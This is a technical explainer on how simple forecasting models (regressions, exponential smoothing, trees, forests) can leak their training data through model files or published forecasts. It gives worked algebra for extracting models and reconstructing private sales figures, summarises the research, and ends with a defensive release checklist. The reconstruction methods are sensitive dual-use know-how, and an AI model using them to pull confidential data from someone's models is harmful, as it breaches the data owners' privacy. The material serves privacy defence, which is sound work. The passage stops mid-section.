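# Model theft, model inversion and data leakage in simple forecasting models: what can be learned and when it matters

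## What simple forecasting models are and what they can give away

A forecasting model is a rule that turns information available today into an estimate of a future number, such as next week's sales or tomorrow's electricity use. Organisations fit these rules to their past records, and the fitted rule retains some information about them. An outsider who obtains the model, or who sees only its forecasts, may be able to copy it or learn something about the data behind it. Most research on these risks concerns neural networks, which can have millions of parameters, and classifiers, which sort cases into categories instead of predicting a quantity. The risks are different for a model with three or ten parameters, which is sometimes safer than these models and sometimes less safe.

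"Data leakage" also means a modelling error in which information that would be unavailable at prediction time is used in training, making the model look more accurate than it is. This is a separate subject because it concerns the quality of forecasts, not what outsiders can learn.

### Inputs, parameters and forecasts

A simple forecasting model predicts a future number with few parameters. Parameters are the numbers that define the model once fitting is over, and the fitting procedure works them out from past records, the training data. Take a retailer that forecasts weekly sales of one product:

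units = 1,200 − 150 × price + 300 × promotion

Promotion is 1 in weeks when the product is on promotion and 0 otherwise. At a price of $4 with no promotion, the forecast is 600 units, and a promotion raises it to 900. At $5 with no promotion, it is 450. The retailer may have needed three years of weekly records to fit this equation, but the model stores only three numbers. Each has a plain business meaning. For instance, one is the drop of 150 units in weekly sales for each dollar added to the price.

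The equation is a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fitted coefficient and adds the results. The other common kinds of simple model work as follows.

- Exponential smoothing takes a weighted average of the previous forecast and the latest actual figure: new forecast = (1 − α) × old forecast + α × latest sales, where α lies between 0 and 1.
- Autoregression is a regression on the series' own recent past: next value = a₀ + a₁ × last value + a₂ × the value before that, and so on for a fixed number of steps.
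- Nearest neighbours looks up the past weeks that most resemble the coming one and averages their sales.
- A decision tree asks a chain of yes/no questions ("is the price below $4.50?") and forecasts the average sales of the training weeks that gave the same answers.
- A forest averages the forecasts of many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the records.

These methods are old but remain competitive. Exponential smoothing beat 92.5% of the entries in the M5 competition, a large retail sales forecasting contest, according to the textbook chapter *Exponential smoothing* (Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, 2023). According to *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020), the winner was a gradient-boosted tree model, a heavier relative of the forest, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

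For leak risk, the main difference between these models is how much of the training data they store. Exponential smoothing needs only α, the last forecast and the newest sales figure. Older sales are blended into the last forecast, with a weight that shrinks every week. With α at 0.2, the latest week has a weight of 20% and the week ten weeks before it about 2%. A nearest-neighbour model has to store the past weeks themselves so that it can look them up. Trees fall between the two, since each branch stores the average sales of the training weeks that end in it. That average may cover forty weeks, but if the branch ends in a single week, it is that week's exact sales.

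### What an outsider may want, and with what access

The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. Four of the objectives it lists matter for a forecasting model.

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its outputs. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists other names for it, including "model stealing", "copy attack" and "duplication attack". The attacker may want the learned parameters or only a model that behaves like the original. In the retailer's case, the two goals are equivalent because an equation of that form can match every forecast only if it has the same three numbers. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that extraction works against commercial prediction services.

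In membership inference, the outsider already has a record, or a person's whole set of records, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. This can matter even when the outsider learns nothing else. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where knowing that someone took part reveals that they have the disease.

Model inversion means using a model's output and some known inputs to infer an unknown input about a person or firm. In the best-known case, a study of dosing for the blood thinner warfarin, the unknown input was a patient's genotype. NIST instead calls this attribute inference and uses "model inversion" for attacks that rebuild a typical example of a category, such as a representative image. Those attacks have no close counterpart for a sales forecast.

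Reconstruction reveals the most, because it recovers all or part of the training records. NIST traces the idea to Dinur and Nissim, who recovered individuals' data from published linear statistics, not from neural networks. Regression coefficients are also statistics computed from many records.

NIST lists one more objective, property inference, which means learning facts about the training data as a whole. This hardly needs separate treatment in a small regression, because anyone who copies the model also learns facts of this kind, such as the figure of 150 units per dollar.

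What an outsider can learn depends on their access. With forecast access, the outsider sees only the forecasts the owner releases. With query access, the outsider can send chosen inputs to the model and read the outputs, for example through a planning tool that the retailer shares with its suppliers. With file access, the outsider has the saved model and can run it privately as often as needed. Security papers usually use "black-box" for attacks where the attacker has query access and little other knowledge, and "grey-box" or "white-box" where the attacker knows more about the model's internals. None of the six attacker capabilities in NIST's list describes someone who only reads released outputs, although that is probably the most common kind of outsider for a forecasting model.

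The grid below gives a retail example for each combination worth worrying about. Some examples use the retailer's equation, and others assume the retailer chose a different kind of model.

| Aim | Forecast access | Query access | File access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model (model extraction) | A rival matches several weeks of released forecasts with shelf prices and promotions, then solves for the coefficients | A supplier tries three settings in the planning tool (forecasts: 600, 450 and 900) and solves for the coefficients | A departing analyst opens the file and reads 1,200, −150 and 300 |
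| Membership (membership inference) | – | A rival holds one shop's sales history and checks whether a vendor's model, trained on many shops, predicts that history unusually well | The rival runs the same check offline, with no limit on attempts |
| An unknown attribute (model inversion) | A rival knows that the price will stay at $4, sees the forecast rise from 600 to 900 and infers a promotion | A supplier knows the price and the final forecast of 900, tries promotion = 0 and promotion = 1, and keeps the setting that fits | The supplier does the same sum from the equation |
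| The records themselves (reconstruction) | The retailer uses exponential smoothing with α = 1, so each forecast equals the latest week's sales | A model that uses one nearest neighbour answers each query with the sales of a real past week | The file of a nearest-neighbour model contains the table of past weeks |

One cell is empty because a membership test needs the model's output for the record being tested, and released forecasts cover only dates after the training data. The test becomes possible if the owner also publishes the model's estimates for past weeks, for example to advertise its accuracy.

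If suppliers can query the retailer's equation freely, restricting access to the model file does little to protect it, because three well-chosen queries reveal everything in the file. Restricting access matters much more for a nearest-neighbour model, because its file contains the sales history.

### The baseline guess

The size of a leak is how much the model improves on an outsider's baseline guess, which is the best guess they could make without the model. If a model shows only that ice cream sells in summer, it has leaked nothing, because anyone could have guessed that.

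Suppose the retailer runs a promotion in one week out of five. A rival who always guesses "no promotion" is right 80% of the time without using the model. If a method of inferring promotions from forecasts is right 82% of the time, it has added only two percentage points. The jump from 600 to 900 units at an unchanged price reveals much more, because it almost always settles whether there is a promotion. When the unknown is a quantity, such as last week's sales, the leak is the amount by which the model reduces the error in the rival's estimate.

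Researchers have not always checked whether an attack does better than guessing without the model. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) made this comparison for published methods of inferring a hidden attribute. When the task was to infer people's race from census data, always guessing the most common value was right 78% of the time, while two of the attacks were right only 6% of the time. The best attack that could query the model reached 83%, but an ordinary statistical estimate from similar records, made without the model, reached 82%.

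The baseline also depends on what the attacker already knows. Jayaraman and Evans had each method pick the 100 patients in hospital data most likely to be Hispanic. For an outsider with 5,000 similar records, 62% of the picks were correct without the model, and an attack that used the model's internals raised that only to 64%. With just 50 similar records, the figures were 24% and 50%. These models were neural-network classifiers, and the attack with the larger gain examined individual neurons, which a regression does not have, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a demand model would leak. Comparing what an attacker can guess with and without the model still applies fully. A rival that has tracked the retailer's shelf prices and flyers for years learns less from the demand equation than a newcomer to the market does.

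Jayaraman and Evans point out that much of what an attacker could learn from their models was about the population in general, and it helped the attacker as much with people outside the training data as with people in it. The retailer's price coefficient is similar, because it describes how shoppers respond to price and would barely change if any one week were deleted from the training data.

Two rates measure how well a membership inference test works. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Labelling everyone a member scores 100% on both, and tossing a coin scores about 50% on both, but neither method can tell members from non-members. A test can do so only if its true positive rate is clearly higher than its false positive rate. A claim that a particular firm or household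 is a member is worth making only if the false positive rate is close to zero.

### Overfitting, and one series against many

Membership tests rely on overfitting, which means that a model makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data. If the errors are the same on both, the size of an error doesn't indicate whether a record was in the training data.

Few parameters and plenty of data keep the gap small. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, use a standard result that makes this exact. Scale errors to run from 0 to 1, let N be the number of training records and let H be the number of different functions the fitting procedure can choose from. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

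error on new data < error on training data + √[(ln H + ln(2/δ)) / 2N]

With 1,000 candidate functions, 100 records and δ at 5%, the last term is 0.23. With 10,000 records it falls to 0.023. The formula assumes independent records, which weekly sales are not, and describes a worst case, so it indicates the direction of the effect rather than its size. Still, it helps explain why even a simple model can memorise its training data. The retailer's three coefficients can hold little detail about individual weeks when fitted to three years of data. If the retailer had used only three weeks, each with a different setting, the equation would fit them exactly, and anyone who knew those weeks' prices and promotions could work out the sales. A model with one nearest neighbour usually makes no error on its training data, however many weeks it holds, because the closest match to a stored week is the same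 week.

The number of series used to fit the model also matters. A local model learns from one series, such as one product's sales, so the owner fits a separate model for each product. A global model learns a single set of parameters from many series. Global models need not be large. *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* (2023) describes a method that cuts every series into short runs of past values, stacks the runs from all the series into one table and fits an ordinary regression or a random forest to it. A retailer with 1,000 products would store 3,000 numbers if it fitted a three-parameter autoregression to each product, but only three if it fitted one to all the products together.

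Whose data trained a local model is rarely a secret. A retailer's demand model is known to come from the retailer's sales, but it can leak that business's price response, its promotions and perhaps its recent figures. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) points out that popular software for local models re-estimates the parameters for every forecast, so those figures can be very recent. A global model may be trained on data from many households or client firms, and the fact that a particular one took part can then be sensitive.

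Pooling tends to dilute each participant's influence on the model, but this isn't guaranteed. Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that for any collection of local models, each fitted to one series, there is a global model fitted to all the series that produces the same forecasts. A pooled model with enough capacity can therefore hold as much detail about each series as separate models would. A three-coefficient regression across fifty shops lacks that capacity, but a forest whose trees branch down to single records may well have it.

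The direct evidence on global forecasting models comes from neural networks. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds on household electricity use and on recordings of brain activity. They found it easier to detect whether someone's data had been used in training when the training data covered fewer people. Although they stopped training early to limit overfitting, the better of their electricity models made errors about 40% larger on unseen households than on those it had trained on. Each household supplied 14,881 overlapping records, so an outsider who held a household's full history could combine weak evidence from thousands of records. A small linear regression should show a much smaller difference in error between training households and new ones, which would leave less evidence to combine. The effect of having few participants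 is more likely to apply to linear regression too, because each participant then noticeably affects the coefficients.

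## Checking what a saved model file contains

A saved model can contain far more than it needs to make forecasts. The retailer's equation consists of three numbers, but the file that a statistics program saves after fitting it often also includes the three years of weekly sales. The software keeps the sales figures so that analysts can plot errors and run tests later without refitting. Anyone who receives the file can read those figures without an attack.

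*Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, 2023) includes the saved description of a simple linear regression fitted to four observations of two variables. The description contains all four observations. A person cannot read the same description in binary form, so someone checking the file by eye would miss the observations.

### What each type of model stores

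The table is a guide to what to look for in files saved by common software for simple forecasting models. Defaults change between versions, so the table doesn't replace opening the file.

| Saved object | Training data inside | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression in scikit-learn (Python) | None, only the coefficients | Nothing to remove |
| Linear regression in R (`lm`) | The table of inputs and sales, the fitted values and the residuals | `model = FALSE` drops only the table, so save `coef(fit)` instead |
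| Results from statsmodels (Python) | The original data, fitted values and residuals | Save with `remove_data=True`, then check that forecasting still works |
| Exponential smoothing in R (`HoltWinters`, `ets`) | The whole series and its fitted values | Save only the smoothing weights and the final state |
| Prophet, Meta's forecasting library | The whole history | The standard save function has no switch for this |
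| Nearest neighbours | Every record | Impossible, because the model needs them |
| Gaussian process | Every record | Impossible in the standard form |
| Support vector regression | The inputs of some records | Possible only for the linear version, by saving its coefficients |
| Decision tree or forest | Averages and record counts for each leaf; R's `rpart` also keeps the full list of target values | A minimum leaf size, and `y = FALSE` in `rpart` |

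Residuals are easy to overlook. A residual is the actual value minus the fitted value, so anyone with a file that contains both can work out the actual values, even after someone deletes the data table. If the fitted value for a week is 600 and the residual is −12, the retailer sold 588 units. In R, when an analyst fits a regression inside a function, the saved object can also contain everything else that existed inside that function, including the raw data.

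Models that forecast by comparison need to keep past records. Besides nearest neighbours, these include the Gaussian process, which forecasts from a combination of all past weeks, weighted by their similarity to the week being forecast. Support vector regression ignores errors smaller than a set tolerance, so it keeps the inputs of only those records whose errors reach it. Ritchie and colleagues warn that researchers often don't know that such files contain raw data, and that the staff who check them can't always tell data from parameters.

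Files saved next to the model need the same check. For example, analysts often regard a matrix profile as safe to share. It summarizes a time series by giving the distance from each short stretch to its closest match elsewhere in the series. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports a 2026 result showing that a matrix profile can be enough to reconstruct the original series accurately.

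### Coefficients that give away one record

Once the stored data has been removed, a linear regression is usually the safest of these models. Secure research facilities class regression coefficients as "safe statistics", which they release after minimal checks. Ritchie and colleagues explain that every coefficient depends on all the records, so in practice no single coefficient exposes an individual record.

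They note one exception. A regression whose only inputs are one or two yes/no variables is really a table of averages. Suppose the retailer forecasts a product from promotion alone, and the product has been on promotion only once:

units = 600 + 305 × promotion

The 600 is the average of the ordinary weeks, and 600 + 305 = 905 is the exact sales figure for the promoted week.

A larger regression can have the same problem, often because forecasters add an indicator for a one-off event, such as a store reopening. The indicator is 1 in that week and 0 in all others, so ordinary least squares fits that week perfectly. If the retailer's equation includes the term + 410 × reopening, and the price that week was $4 with no promotion, the store sold exactly 600 + 410 = 1,010 units. The event won't recur, so the owner can delete its coefficient before sharing the model without affecting its forecasts.

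### Leaves that hold a single record

If the owner of a decision tree sets no limits, the software keeps splitting until the records in each leaf, or final branch, are identical or there is only one left. Take a tree grown on five weeks:

| Week | Price | Promotion | Units sold | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | No | 612 | No promotion, price up to $4.25 |
| 2 | $4.00 | Yes | 905 | Promotion, price up to $4.50 |
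| 3 | $4.50 | No | 518 | No promotion, price from $4.25 to $4.75 |
| 4 | $5.00 | No | 447 | No promotion, price above $4.75 |
| 5 | $5.00 | Yes | 760 | Promotion, price above $4.50 |

The tree splits first on promotion, which reduces the error most, and then on price. It ends with five leaves of one week each, so each leaf's "average" is that week's exact sales. The file usually also includes the number of records in each leaf, so an outsider can see that these figures are exact. The file gives each price only as a range, but anyone who has seen the shelf prices can fill in the exact value.

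With a minimum leaf size of 10, the software can't split these five weeks, so the tree stores only their average, 648.4. With three years of data it can split, but every leaf must average at least ten weeks. Suppose one leaf holds ten weeks without a promotion at about $4, with sales of 612, 595, 604, 588, 621, 599, 607, 583, 610 and 601. The file then contains only the average of these figures, 602.

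A much smaller minimum may not be enough. Scikit-learn stores the average and variance of the values in each leaf. If weeks 1 and 3 share a leaf, the file contains an average of 565 and a variance of 2,209, whose square root is 47. The two sales figures must therefore be 565 − 47 = 518 and 565 + 47 = 612.

Even a leaf that averages ten weeks gives limited protection. In the example above, someone who guesses 602 for any of the ten weeks is wrong by at most 19 units, or about 3%. The average hides what was unusual about each week but still shows the normal level of sales, which may be all a rival cares about.

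Some averages also reveal every value behind them. Electricity use can't be negative, so if a leaf covers 40 hours and its average is zero, the household used no electricity in any of those hours. A larger minimum leaf size doesn't prevent this.

In a global model, the ten records in a leaf may all come from the same household or shop. The minimum should therefore apply to the number of different households or shops, but standard software counts only records.

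Repeated releases can also undo the protection. Suppose the retailer refits the tree after one more week, the splits stay the same, and the leaf's average moves from 602 over ten weeks to 604 over eleven. The new week's sales must then be 11 × 604 − 10 × 602 = 624.

### Rebuilding the training data from a forest

Each tree in a random forest groups the same records differently. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone with the file can combine these groupings to reconstruct the training data. The attack uses only the splits in each tree and the number of training records of each class that reached each node, both of which scikit-learn saves by default.

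They illustrate the idea with four records, each with four yes/no attributes and a class:

| Record | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker has two trees fitted to this table but not the table itself. One branch of the first tree shows that both class 0 records have the value 0 for attributes 2 and 3, which fills in four cells. The second tree shows that one class 1 record has the value 0 for attribute 2 and the other has 1. But a count usually shows how many records meet a condition, not which ones, so the hard part is matching records across trees.

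Ferry and colleagues leave the matching to a constraint solver, a general-purpose program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions. The unknowns are all the cells of the table and the leaf that each record reaches in each tree. The main conditions are:

- Each record belongs to one class and ends in one leaf of every tree.
- The number of records of each class in each leaf equals the count in the file.
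- A record's attributes satisfy every split on the way to its leaf.

Any table that meets all the conditions could have produced the forest. Each extra tree adds conditions and rules out more tables.

Bagging makes this harder because the software trains each tree on a random draw from the records, with replacement. A tree may use one record three times and leave out another, so the counts no longer correspond to single records. The solver must also estimate how often each tree used each record, and it searches for the table that makes the observed forest most probable.

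The experiments used data on criminal offenders in Florida (15 yes/no attributes), incomes from the US census (20) and credit card customers (22). Ferry and colleagues drew 100 records at random, trained forests of up to 100 trees, and measured the share of cells the reconstruction got wrong. Without bagging, the error fell to zero on all three datasets for the deepest forests. For 100 trees with no depth limit, the solver took about 100 to 200 seconds on average.

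With bagging, the attack recovered about 90–95% of the data. A follow-up paper, *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025), reports that random guessing gets 74–79% of the cells right on the same datasets. An attacker who knew how common each attribute was would probably do better than random guessing. The forest therefore reveals a good deal even with bagging, but much less than the 90–95% figure suggests.

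Unlike membership tests, this attack did not depend on overfitting. Ferry and colleagues trained one set of forests without bagging on records of 1,500 offenders. These forests were right 70% of the time on their training data and 65% on new data, a fairly small gap. The solver still recovered every cell, in about two hours on average. Good performance on new data is therefore no evidence that a forest's file is safe to share.

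### How far this applies to forecasting forests

The attack requires the model file, and the experiments tested it only on classification with yes/no attributes. Ferry and colleagues describe how to extend it to numerical attributes, but the solver can then recover only a value's range between two splits, such as a price between $4.25 and $4.75.

A forecasting forest also stores different information. Its leaves contain average sales instead of counts by class. No experiment in either paper tests this case, but simple algebra suggests that it can be worse for the owner, because every average is an equation. Take three weeks with sales of 612, 595 and 604, and three trees that each put a different pair of them in one leaf:

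- (week 1 + week 2) / 2 = 603.5
- (week 2 + week 3) / 2 = 599.5
- (week 1 + week 3) / 2 = 608

No leaf holds a single week, but the three equations have only one solution, the exact sales. Larger leaves need more equations, and a forest can supply many. Over 156 weeks, a tree with a minimum leaf size of 10 can have up to 15 leaves, so 100 trees can supply up to 1,500 averages. Many of these averages are redundant. Weeks with identical inputs always fall in the same leaf, so the averages reveal only their combined sales.

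To set up the equations, the outsider must know which weeks are in each leaf. This is realistic if the inputs are shelf prices, promotions and dates, but much less so if they include last week's sales, which the outsider is trying to find.

Bagging may also protect a forecasting forest less than the experiments suggest. Ferry and colleagues traced its protective effect to uncertainty about how often each tree used each record. When they supplied the best estimate of these counts, the error fell close to zero. Recent versions of scikit-learn save a random seed for each tree, which is enough to regenerate the row numbers that the tree drew. Rows in a sales table are usually in date order, so the row numbers would identify the weeks. Neither paper tries this, but an owner who relies on bagging should remove the seeds from the file.

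### Forests trained with differential privacy

Differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training, is the usual proposal for limiting such leaks. Gorgé and colleagues tested it on forests whose splits are chosen at random. Only the class counts in each leaf come from the data, and the training method adds random noise to them. A smaller value of the parameter epsilon means more noise. The trees share the total epsilon, so in a forest of ten trees with an epsilon of 1, each tree gets 0.1.

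The attack extends the earlier one by having the solver search for the most probable combination of a data table and noise values that explains the published counts. The table below gives the share of cells the solver got wrong for forests of ten trees, each five splits deep, trained on 100 records.

| Epsilon | Offenders | Census incomes | Credit card customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | 31% | 32% |
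| 1 | 16% | 19% | 24% |
| 5 | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| 10 | 6% | 13% | 16% |
| 30 | 5% | 11% | 13% |
| Random guessing | 21% | 25% | 26% |

At an epsilon of 0.1, the attack did worse than random guessing, but the forests often predicted no better than a rule that always picks the most common class. At an epsilon of 5, which many practitioners consider protective, the attack's error on the offender data was a third of the random baseline.

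Small differences from the baseline mean little. For example, the error for single trees seven splits deep on the census data was 22% at an epsilon of 0.1 and 27% at an epsilon of 5, although the lower epsilon adds more noise and should raise the error. For ten trees at an epsilon of 5 or more, the error is too far below the baseline to dismiss in the same way.

Leaks also depended on the number of trees and were typically worst with five to ten. Smaller forests contain less information, and in larger ones each tree gets a smaller share of epsilon. A few forests with one tree, or with 20 to 30, predicted better than the trivial rule and still gave the attacker no advantage.

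These results are discouraging for an owner with a short sales history, because the same amount of noise distorts small counts more than large ones. With 100 records spread over 32 leaves, the average leaf holds about three. An owner with 100,000 records can put many more in each leaf, and the same noise would then hardly change the forecasts. The experiments didn't test datasets that large, or forests that store averages instead of counts.

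### How secure research facilities check models before release

Trusted research environments are secure facilities where approved researchers analyse confidential data, such as health records, and staff check every result before it leaves. Staff have checked tables and regressions for decades. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes software that automates part of this work and leaves the decision to a person. Trained models are newer to these facilities. Jefferson, Liley and colleagues published draft recommendations for releasing them in *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (2022), along with tools that simulate attacks.

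Those tools developed into SACRO-ML, a free Python package that Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, describe. It works in three stages:

1. Before training, the package compares the researcher's settings with limits that the facility has set in a file researchers can't edit. One of these is the minimum leaf size. The scikit-learn default is 1, which Smith and colleagues call risky.
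2. After training, it attacks the model. One test removes an attribute from a record and checks whether the model helps to restore it. The test counts this as a leak only if it works more often for training records than for new ones.
3. It writes a report for the staff who decide on the release. It also flags models whose settings someone changed after training.

The package's wrappers for trees and forests are written for classifiers, so the owner of a forecasting model would find it easier to reuse the procedure than the code.

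Because simulated attacks take time, *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) proposes quicker checks to run first. It adapts three rules that facilities already apply to tables and regressions. The number of records should exceed the number of parameters by at least ten, every group of records that the model treats alike should meet a minimum size, and the model should never be completely certain of a class, because that would disclose something about everyone in the group. In a forecasting model, the equivalent of that certainty is the leaf with an average of zero.

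Preen and Smith compared these rules with the results of a strong membership attack on more than 73,000 combinations of dataset, model type and settings. Models that broke all the rules were almost always vulnerable to some degree, so a failed check is a good reason to withhold a model. A passed check doesn't show that a model is safe, because models that broke none of the rules were often vulnerable too.

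The riskiest settings were similar across datasets: deep trees, many trees, small leaves and no bagging. Avoiding them reduced accuracy only slightly. On one medical dataset, ruling out the risky forests lowered the best achievable accuracy by 0.005 and the attack's success by 0.13, both on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The right level of checking depends on the data. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting projects into tiers by the likelihood of an attack and the severity of a possible leak. *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* argues that a model trained on household or patient records may itself count as personal data, which would bring the file under data protection law.

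For a simple forecasting model, these practices and the examples above lead to the following checklist:

1. Open the file on a computer that has no access to the training data, and list everything in it. Treat any list with one entry per training record as training data. An unexpectedly large file is a warning sign, since three coefficients need almost no space.
2. Save only what the model needs to forecast, and confirm that the forecasts haven't changed.
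3. Subtract the number of parameters from the number of records. A three-coefficient regression fitted to eight weeks of a new product leaves five, which is below the minimum of ten.
4. Delete the coefficients of one-off events, and look for other yes/no inputs that apply to only a few records.
5. Find the smallest leaf in every tree, counting different customers or shops as well as records. Look for leaves in which all the values are the same.
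6. In a forest, use bagging, limit the depth and the number of trees, and remove record counts, variances and random seeds if the forecasts don't need them.
7. Compare the file with earlier versions that the same people have received, because the difference between two versions can reveal the newest records.
8. If the data concerns people or client firms, simulate attacks before release and have someone who didn't build the model review the results.

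## Working out what published forecasts reveal

Publishing forecasts can reveal an owner's recent data even if the model file stays secret. Simple models often calculate each forecast directly from the latest private figures, and an outsider can reverse the calculation to recover them. This requires the published numbers, some algebra and sometimes a sales figure that is already public, but no queries to the model.

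### Recovering sales from exponential smoothing

Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, calls simple exponential smoothing the most widely used time series model in business. Each new forecast averages the latest sales, with weight α, and the old forecast, with weight 1 − α. Anyone who has both forecasts and knows α can therefore work out the sales figure:

latest sales = old forecast + (new forecast − old forecast) / α

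If α is 0.3 and a retailer's weekly forecast rises from 100 to 106 units, the retailer must have sold 100 + 6 / 0.3 = 120 units. The outsider needs two consecutive releases to calculate this. As SAS's *Equations for the Smoothing Models* shows, simple smoothing gives the same forecast for every future week, so a single release contains only one distinct number.

Without α, the outsider can still tell from the rise in the forecast that sales were higher than the old forecast, and can estimate them by guessing α. The online lesson *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting* gives a practical range for α of about 0.1 to 0.3, which would put sales between 120 and 160 units.

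One known sales figure is enough to calculate α, which is the change in the forecast divided by the difference between actual sales and the old forecast. If the 120 units become public, α = 6 / 20 = 0.3. A total for several weeks also works. Suppose the forecasts for four weeks are 100, 106, 103 and 109, the next forecast is 112, and the retailer then reports sales of 458 units for the four weeks. The four forecasts add up to 418, so sales exceeded them by 40 units. The forecast rose by 12, from 100 to 112, so α = 12 / 40 = 0.3. The outsider can now split the four-week total into weekly sales of 120, 96, 123 and 119.

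Sales can still be recovered when the model includes a trend. Suppose last week's release gave 100 and 102 for the next two weeks, and this week's gives 108.6 and 111.2. The gap of 2.6 is the current trend, and subtracting it from 108.6 leaves a level of 106. That is 6 above last week's forecast of 100, so by the same smoothing rule as before, sales were again 100 + 6 / 0.3 = 120.

*Protecting Time Series Data with Minimal Forecast Loss* (Schneider and Lee, 2021) uses the same equations to study how much forecasts worsen when an owner alters confidential data before sharing it. Changing one observation by 20 units changes the next simple forecast by α × 20, or 6 units here. In reverse, a 6-unit error in reading the forecast becomes a 20-unit error in the recovered sales, so a small α gives some protection.

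### Forecasts that repeat or average past figures

Some methods are even easier to reverse. The table gives an example for each.

| Method | How it forecasts | Published forecasts | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Repeats the last figure | 588 | Last week's sales were 588 |
| Seasonal naive | Repeats the figure from the same week last year | 905 | Sales in that week last year were 905 |
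| Drift | Extends a straight line from the first figure through the last | 620.4, then 620.8 | Last week's sales were 620 |
| Four-week moving average | Averages the last four weeks | 600 last week, 610 this week | The newest week beat the week that dropped out by 40 units |
| Historical mean | Averages all weeks | 600 after 50 weeks, 601 after 51 | The newest week's sales were 51 × 601 − 50 × 600 = 651 |

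Owners have good reasons to use these methods. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites a finding that half of the forecasts across several businesses were no better than the naive one. But a naive forecast repeats the latest sales figure, so publishing the forecast reveals that figure.

A forecast that repeats a household's half-hourly electricity readings from last week can reveal who lives there as well as how much electricity they use. Aly, Al-Ali and colleagues (2023), in *A Blackbox Model Is All You Need to Breach Privacy*, trained a classifier to infer household traits from raw readings in Ireland. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 86 for whether someone lived alone and 83 for whether the household had children. When they could only query a neural network trained on each household's data, the scores were 81 and 77. An outsider doesn't need such an attack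 against a seasonal naive forecast, because the forecast contains the raw readings. One week of readings would reveal less than the roughly 18 months of data in the study, but an outsider can build a longer record by saving every release.

### Recovering sales from an autoregression

A single release of forecasts from an autoregression can reveal the latest sales figure if it covers several weeks ahead. With one lag, each forecast moves a fixed fraction of the way back towards the long-run mean. For example, the retailer might publish forecasts of 140, 132 and 125.6 for the next three weeks.

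1. The forecasts fall by 8 and then by 6.4, so the coefficient is 6.4 / 8 = 0.8.
2. The second forecast follows from the first: 132 = mean + 0.8 × (140 − mean). The mean is therefore 100.
3. The first forecast follows from last week's sales: 140 = 100 + 0.8 × (sales − 100). Sales were therefore 150.

The outsider now has the whole model and the latest observation. As long as the parameters stay the same, the outsider can recover another week's observation from just one forecast in each later release.

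Models with more lags reveal more weeks. Take a model with two lags:

forecast = 20 + 0.5 × last week + 0.3 × the week before

The retailer publishes forecasts of 131 and 130.5. To produce the second forecast, the model used 131 in place of actual sales, which weren't yet available, so 130.5 = 20 + 0.5 × 131 + 0.3 × last week's sales. That gives 150 units for last week. Putting 150 into the equation for the first forecast gives 120 for the week before.

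In general, an outsider who knows the coefficients of a model with p lags can work backwards from p forecasts to recover the last p observations. If the coefficients and constant are unknown, 2p + 1 forecasts are generally enough. The first p forecasts depend directly on private sales, but each later one depends only on earlier forecasts, and the outsider needs p + 1 of these later forecasts to solve for the p coefficients and the constant. A model with one lag therefore takes three forecasts, and a daily model with seven lags takes 15. The method fails if the forecasts hardly vary, for instance because recent sales were all at the mean. If the model also uses prices or promotions, an outsider who knows their values can fit a regression to the published forecasts.

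### What makes recovery harder

Rounding hides the parameters better than it hides the latest sales figure. If the retailer rounds its three forecasts to 140, 132 and 126, the same steps give a coefficient of 0.75, a mean of 108 and sales of about 150.7. The mean is off by 8 units, but the sales figure is off by less than one. The small error in sales is partly luck, since the rounded forecasts are consistent with a coefficient from 0.56 to 1 and sales from 146.5 to 156.7. Even so, the outsider can tell that last week's sales were higher than any of the three forecasts.

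Rounding protects ordinary weeks most. If last week's sales had been 102, the forecasts of 101.6, 101.3 and 101.0 would round to 102, 101 and 101, and the calculation would fail. An unusual week moves the forecasts further, so its effect is still visible after rounding, but it is often the week the owner most wants to hide.

Rounding exponential smoothing forecasts to whole units shifts the recovered sales figure by at most 2.8 units if α is 0.3, and by at most 9.5 if α is 0.1. Rounding to the nearest ten makes these limits ten times as large. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2 units to each forecast causes a typical error of about 8 units in the recovered figure when α is 0.3. If the forecasts already miss by 10 units on average, this noise hardly affects their accuracy. *Differentially Private Filtering* (2012) makes the general point that an owner can add noise and still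 publish accurate results when each input has only a small effect on the output.

In a longer autoregression, a small last coefficient magnifies errors because the outsider has to divide by it. If the 0.3 in the two-lag model were 0.05, an error of half a unit in the second forecast would throw off the outsider's estimate of last week's sales by 10 units and the estimate for the week before by 100.

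Some models also correct for their latest error, using what statisticians call a moving-average term. For example:

forecast = 20 + 0.8 × last sales − 0.5 × last error

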